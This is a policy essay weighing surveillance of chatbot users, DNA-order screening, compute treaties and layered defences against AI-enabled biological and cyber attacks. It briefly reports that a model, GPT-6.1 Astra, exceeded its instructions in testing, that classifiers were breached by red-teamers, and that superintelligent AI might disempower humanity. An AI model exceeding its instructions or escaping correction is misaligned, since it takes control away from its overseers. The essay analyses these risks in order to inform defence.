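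The rules for reporting also remain unclear. In Florida, Anthropic reported a user who had used Claude as a diary, after software flagged an entry and a reviewer judged it a credible threat. BusinessToday's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that she faces a charge under a law on written threats that another person may view. The case may test whether that law covers a private conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic made two referrals within six weeks, including this one. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the company has published no threshold for either.

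Legal liability could push companies to report too much. A company that can lose a lawsuit over a missed warning, but pays nothing when its report leads to a needless police visit, has a reason to report whenever it is in doubt.

### Why most alarms would be false

When dangerous users are very rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 1.2 billion users and 120 of them are dangerous. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 108 true alarms and about 1.2 million false ones, so about one alarm in 11,000 is genuine.

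In general, if a fraction *b* of users is dangerous, and the filter catches a fraction *c* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, then:

share of alarms that are genuine = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching more of the dangerous users would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 120 would still raise 10,000 false alarms for each true one. Half the alarms would be genuine only if the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless user in 11 million. If dangerous people were as common as Bostrom suggests, at one in a million, about one alarm in 1,100 would be genuine.

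Human review can narrow the list. Suppose each of two reviews keeps 90% of the dangerous users on the list and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users still on the list | Harmless users still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 108 | 1,200,000 |
| First review | 97 | 12,000 |
| Second review | 87 | 120 |

At ten minutes per alarm, the first review would take 200,000 hours, or about 120 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that. But the table assumes that reviewers can recognise harmless users whom the filter wrongly flagged. A vaccine researcher whose questions trigger the filter may look just as suspicious to a human reviewer. If each review cleared only half of the harmless users, 300,000 would still be flagged after the last one.

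After the first review, there are about 124 harmless people for each dangerous one. Bostrom thought that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Few people would accept that before such a disaster.

An error rate that is tolerable for blocking answers can be intolerable for reporting users to the police. A refusal only inconveniences the 1.2 million people, many of whom can rephrase the question, but if the service calls the police, they may get a visit. OpenAI's figure of about 200 referrals in three months suggests that it reports only a tiny fraction of suspicious conversations. A high threshold for reporting spares most harmless users but makes the company more likely to dismiss a real warning.

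### Watching fewer people

The second step in the inference, from watching some users to watching all of them, fails if most users can't reach the dangerous capability. Suppose a developer gives the public a filtered model and offers the full one to 100,000 vetted users, 12 of whom are dangerous. The same filter would raise about 11 true alarms and 100 false ones. Investigators could look into every alarm, and the vetted users would have agreed to monitoring when they applied.

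This is a strong argument for trusted access and another reason to filter training data. If the public model lacks the knowledge and can't easily derive it, there is less reason to monitor its users. The developer still has to keep outsiders from using vetted accounts. In Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated customers used a single account through a reseller, so monitoring the account didn't show who was doing the research.

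Governments can also monitor orders for materials instead of the questions people ask. Ordering equipment is a further step than asking about it, and far fewer people do it. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies supply DNA as a service instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. The authorities would then learn about unusual orders without learning what everyone else reads or asks.

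But buyers can disguise what they want. Anthropic found a Russian procurement manager using Claude to buy goods with civilian and military uses through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. The messages to suppliers hid the final customer, and each request looked ordinary. Checks on materials work best when a supplier has to establish who will use the goods. They don't work at all for hacking tools, which need no special materials.

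### Finding violations without exposing everyone else

Bostrom suggests that "structured transparency" could make surveillance less dangerous. Under this approach, a decision-maker gets only the information they need, and the system operates only if several independent parties agree. This can be applied to AI use in a few ways.

A company can study how people use a model without staff reading individual conversations. Software summarises the conversations, removes personal details, groups similar ones and hides any group with too few people in it. Anthropic's Clio tool works roughly like this. This method can reveal a new kind of fraud involving hundreds of accounts, but it misses a lone attacker because it hides small groups.

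Cryptographic matching lets two parties check a single item against a secret list without seeing each other's data. They learn only whether there is a match. This works well for DNA orders, because a sequence either resembles one on the list or doesn't, but much less well for conversations, because a dangerous intention has no fixed wording that a list could contain.

A company could also encrypt stored conversations and divide the key among, say, itself, a court and a privacy regulator. Suppose the key is the digit 7. The company holds a 4, the court an 8 and the regulator a 5. The shares add up to 17, and the last digit is the key. The company and the court together know only that their shares add up to 12, which is compatible with any key from 0 to 9, so they can't decrypt the conversations without the regulator's share. Real keys are much longer but can be split the same way.

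Dividing the key among three holders makes it hard for any one of them to browse everyone's conversations. It doesn't help investigators decide whose file to open, so the false alarms remain. It also fails if a government controls all three holders. Its main benefit is that an innocent person flagged by the filter keeps their privacy until several parties agree to look.

### Whether someone must watch computers too

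None of this applies to a person who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Some users already combine open and closed models. Anthropic describes a defence researcher in China who used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a model on an internal network.

A government that wanted to close this gap could begin with data centres, which are large and keep records of their customers. But running a model takes much less equipment than training one, so surveillance would have to spread to ordinary companies and eventually to private homes. Encryption would make remote inspection difficult, but Bostrom points out that the cameras in his Panopticon could see what people typed and what was on their screens. Every country would also have to take part. He accepts that, if one engineered pandemic could kill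 billions, other states would treat a country that refused on privacy grounds as a haven for terrorists.

The third step is necessary only for a technology that is catastrophic, needs nothing unusual and leaves no time for defence. Bostrom's imaginary bomb meets these conditions, but today's hacking tools don't, because victims can repair their systems and most attacks fall far short of a catastrophe. An engineered pathogen could be catastrophic, but someone still has to make it, so the authorities can monitor something other than computers. A rule against publishing the parameters of future AI models would also be much less intrusive than surveillance, because it would restrict a few developers instead of everyone with a computer. It would come too late for models that are already public.

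### Chilled research and abuse by governments

People who think someone may be reading their conversations with an AI become more careful about what they ask. Bostrom expects them to be "more guarded and blandly conventional", and critics of compulsory reporting expect some people to stop using chatbots for mental-health support. Both predictions are plausible, especially after the diary case.

False alarms would fall much more heavily on scientists than on the average user. In the base-rate example, a harmless user has, on average, a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. If half of those alarms fell on two million people who work on subjects such as infectious disease, 30% of them would get one. Some would avoid useful research or move to unmonitored models. The platform in the chikungunya case was built partly to meet this demand. Its developer regarded refusals as a nuisance to academic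 customers and sent the refused questions elsewhere. Strict monitoring could therefore leave companies with less information about the research that worries them most.

Governments may also use the powers against their critics. Anthropic's misuse report describes several governments already using AI for this purpose. Accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese security services compiled daily reports on dissidents, and one account produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Two units that Anthropic linked to Iranian security agencies built tools to identify people on social media, and their organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused some of their requests but helped with much of the software.

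In Mali, a Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used it to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can write a dossier on the owner of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the check for one removed from the part that writes the dossiers. AI can now do much of the engineering, so Bostrom's estimate of the cost of mass surveillance may be too high, at least for phone data.

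Anthropic banned the consultant's account. The platform runs on local computers with local models, so the ban didn't shut it down.

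## Options between limiting AI broadly and giving up restraint

The argument leaves societies a choice between broad limits on AI and no restraint, but governments still make narrow bans while promoting AI. A US policy of July 2026 treats some biological research as too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the same administration runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI. If the argument is right, the kind of AI this programme promotes will eventually undermine the ban. Whether the government has to choose between broad limits and no restraint depends on what a broad limit would achieve and how well the measures in between work.

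### Proposals for broad limits

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which more than 70,000 people have signed. Its signatories want a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift it only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. They don't say how anyone would verify compliance with the ban. Society would forgo whatever superintelligence could add to science and medicine, though the institute thinks ordinary AI tools may still bring great gains in health and prosperity.

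The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that could implement such a prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers may use to train a model.

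| Calculation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times the computation allowed by the upper threshold. Members of the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors ongoing access to data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 500 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. A small hidden group could therefore train small models but not large ones, unless it found a way to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

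To prevent that, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods and check compliance through means such as interviews and whistleblowers. The treaty's broad limit would therefore depend partly on a ban on knowledge, the kind of ban it was supposed to replace, and a permitted AI system might rederive the forbidden methods.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence.

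The petition *Pacing the Frontier* is much more cautious. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They want "the option to buy time", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The underlying problem is that no company can risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. The petition would not restrict anything yet, and society would lose no benefits until somebody used the tools.

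None of these proposals would remove the difficulty that narrow bans already face. The Livermore physicists weren't superintelligent, so an AI system could match them without breaching a ban on superintelligence. The draft treaty would stop most further progress, but people could keep using current AI systems, and anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model would still have it. A broad limit would hold the danger near its present level. That could be very valuable if later systems would be far more capable, but societies would still need narrower restraints.

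### The case for minimal restraint

Opponents of a pause think it would make the world less safe. According to Improve the News' digest *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, they argue that people need hands-on experience to build defences against misuse, and that a pause would deny them that experience. They also think the case for a pause rests on assumptions built on one another that real systems have already disproved, and that it is backwards to regulate what nobody has built yet.

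The need to learn from experience is a serious argument for access to AI systems. OpenAI built and tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found that it exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic's contestants found holes in its classifiers by attacking a working system. It is hard to see how anyone could have found those weaknesses from theory. But this argument supports early access for defenders better than it supports access for everyone.

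The other two points are weaker. Experiments so far have left most of the premises uncertain but have not disproved them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans poisons by purpose, so it already covers those that nobody has invented, without restricting ordinary chemistry.

Minimal restraint still includes some restraint. Kurzweil opposed giving up whole technologies but wanted regulators and police, and a person who wants strong defences can also support laws against attacking people. The disagreement is about how much restraint to add before a disaster has shown the need for it.

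### Checks on DNA orders

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make the physical organism, and ordering DNA is often the easiest way to start. On 5 November 2026 the White House made checks on these orders compulsory for part of the American market. Researchers who receive federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.

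The suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) through a screening program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who the customer is, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA-making machines must block any job that a verified program hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

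The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, explains that voluntary checks don't fill the gap because screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Two bills in Congress would require all suppliers to screen.

Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall, who had assessed the horsepox synthesis, pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use or ways of altering DNA that don't require ordering it.

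The policy also applies only in the United States, and China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt the checks anyway if they need them to sell to Americans. That would not affect suppliers without American customers.

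How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose 80% screen, and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would then have a 28% chance of success, rising to 81% with five independent tries. If the first refusal leads to an investigation, however, the buyer may get only one try. The duty to report suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the screening. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers are lax, since a buyer who knew could order from one of them directly.

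Checks on DNA orders leave scientists free to study what they like, and most customers would notice little beyond an occasional delay. If the checks stop enough attackers, the premise that no other restraint works is false for pathogens that people have to build from ordered DNA. The checks are not enough on their own, because they would not stop someone who can make the DNA without ordering it.

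### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, arguing that no single safeguard is enough. Different measures affect different factors, namely how many actors are willing to attack, what share of them could succeed and what share are stopped.

| Measures | Number | What they would mainly change |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models | 3 | Fewer people able to build a weapon |
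| Screen orders for biological materials, and the customers | 1 | More attackers stopped |
| Early warning, tracing attacks to their source, and rapid response to outbreaks | 3 | Fewer willing attackers, and less harm from an attack |
| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | More attackers stopped |

Cutting off materials and information may stop a person working alone. A state programme can get round most barriers, so RAND expects it to respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of detection. Outbreak response can also deter such a programme by reducing what an attack would achieve.

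Sharing warning signs could help when each sign looks harmless alone. An AI company might see an odd series of questions and a DNA supplier might see an unusual order, but neither would have enough reason to act. Combining these signs would require a new system, which would carry the same risk of false alarms and abuse as other surveillance. RAND also warns that some measures will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

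Restricting access could also slow science. Steph Guerra, RAND's lead researcher on the plan, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that she wants large public projects to collect biological data but let only legitimate scientists see the data most open to misuse. This would be a narrow ban on knowledge, and an AI may not be able to get around it by reasoning alone, because the data would come from measurements. The ban could do nothing about data that are already public.

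### How many attackers get through several barriers

Several mediocre barriers can add up to a good one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attacker has to get past an AI system's refusals, monitoring of AI use, checks on DNA orders and ordinary police work. If each barrier stops 60% of the attackers who reach it, and the four work independently, the share who get past all of them is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.6%

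Now suppose AI helps attackers get past three of the barriers, so that each of these stops only 30%. The share that gets through every barrier rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 13.7%, more than five times the earlier share.

The same advantage often helps an attacker past several barriers, but both figures are based on the assumption that getting past one doesn't make getting past the next any more likely. A dishonest scientist at a respected laboratory could use that job to pass the vetting for trusted access, satisfy a DNA supplier and avoid police suspicion. Suppliers that screen against the same list will all miss whatever is not on it. A state can protect its own researchers from every authority in the country.

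Suppose one attacker in ten has an advantage of this kind and gets past all four barriers, while each barrier still stops 60% of all attackers on average. Each barrier must then stop two-thirds of the other attackers, so the share of all attackers who get through is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^4, or 11.1%.

| Share each barrier stops | All barriers independent | One attacker in ten passes everything |
|---|---|---|
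| 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 60% | 13.7% | 18.9% |

A shared weakness also makes extra barriers less useful. A fifth barrier that stops 60% would cut the 13.7% to 5.5% if the barriers were independent, but with the shared weakness it would cut the 18.9% only to 13.0%. At least 10% would still get through however many similar barriers a government added, so it would do better to add protections that fail for different reasons. Vaccines and prepared hospitals are good candidates because they protect people however the attacker got past the other barriers.

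### Defensive research and AI inspectors

Gronvall makes a similar point about the DNA rules, which she considers necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations, which would help against natural epidemics too.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Its first projects will use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as computing, model credits and trusted access. Up to two-thirds of the planned support would therefore come from companies whose models are part of the reason for the lab. The lab is an independent non-profit, but it could lose much of its capacity if the companies withdrew.

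The same government package includes £65 million to monitor for dangerous pathogens and develop countermeasures, and £130 million for cyber defence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. More than half of the cyber money will go to a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This spending supports the case against a pause, since defenders want capable models for the same reasons attackers do. It also supports trusted access, because the government can give a laboratory the strongest models without releasing them to everyone.

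AI might also help inspectors. A start-up called Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind has built a prototype that watermarks proteins designed by its software. A watermark could help investigators trace a protein to the tool that designed it, but an attacker can use a tool that doesn't add one.

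Scher and colleagues want AI chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that show treaty inspectors whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors would then need to make fewer visits, and a device that reports only the type of work would reveal less about a company's secrets. Each government would still have to make sure that its rival hadn't altered the device. An AI system also can't inspect a site that its sensors don't cover, so a government that wanted to cheat would mainly try to keep the site secret.

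### What a delay is worth

Many of these restraints will only postpone the spread of a dangerous capability. A delay is still worth having if people use it to prepare. The time for which society is exposed is roughly:

years exposed = years the defence needs − years until attackers have the capability − years of delay

A defence arrives in time if it is ready by the time an attack becomes possible. Suppose a vaccine programme needs five years and attackers will be able to make the pathogen in two. Society is then exposed for three years, and delaying the attackers by two years cuts this to one. If each exposed year carries a 5% chance of disaster, the delay reduces the total risk from about 14% to 5%.

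The benefit disappears if the ban slows defenders as much as attackers. If a two-year delay for attackers also adds two years to the vaccine programme, society is still exposed for three years, starting two years later. This is the strongest form of the objection that defence needs hands-on experience. It is a stronger argument against a limit that stops all AI progress than against trusted access or DNA checks, which delay attackers while most defenders keep working.

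Short delays may not be enough for government to act. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The American DNA policy came out 15 months after its deadline and won't take full effect for most of another year. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, which would be long enough to finish a policy like that one.

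A delay also has to begin before the capability spreads. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for governments to develop the tools for a slowdown before it is needed. That seems sensible even for people who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary, since having the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. Scher and colleagues add that chips will spread and supply chains will become less concentrated, so a limit that can be verified now may not be verifiable later.

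### Where defence may not keep up

Biology is the most worrying case. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises work by a RAND team, which found that attackers have the overall advantage because a single pathogen that gets past defences could cause a global catastrophe. Defenders' only clear advantage is better access to money, equipment and open science, and this may shrink as the tools become cheaper.

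Screening may also weaken as AI improves. Most current programs compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes the same criticism of fixed lists, though it considers today's AI systems far from making new organisms easy to design. The slow pace of defences is another problem. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports trials in which AI help with planning biological weapons improved within months, while RAND expects some defences to take years. The trials judged only written plans, so they don't show that anyone could carry them out.

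Defence can keep up with attacks better in software, though owners of equipment that can't be updated would have to use the delay to replace it. Chemical weapons are easier to defend against than pathogens because the victims can't infect anyone else. There is little defence against a nuclear explosion, but governments can control the uranium and plutonium needed to make the weapons.

Scher and colleagues think people could not defend against superintelligent AI after the fact, because a system able to disempower humanity would not let people correct their mistake. If this is right, a delay is useful only if it lasts until researchers know how to make such a system safe, which Scher and colleagues accept could take decades.
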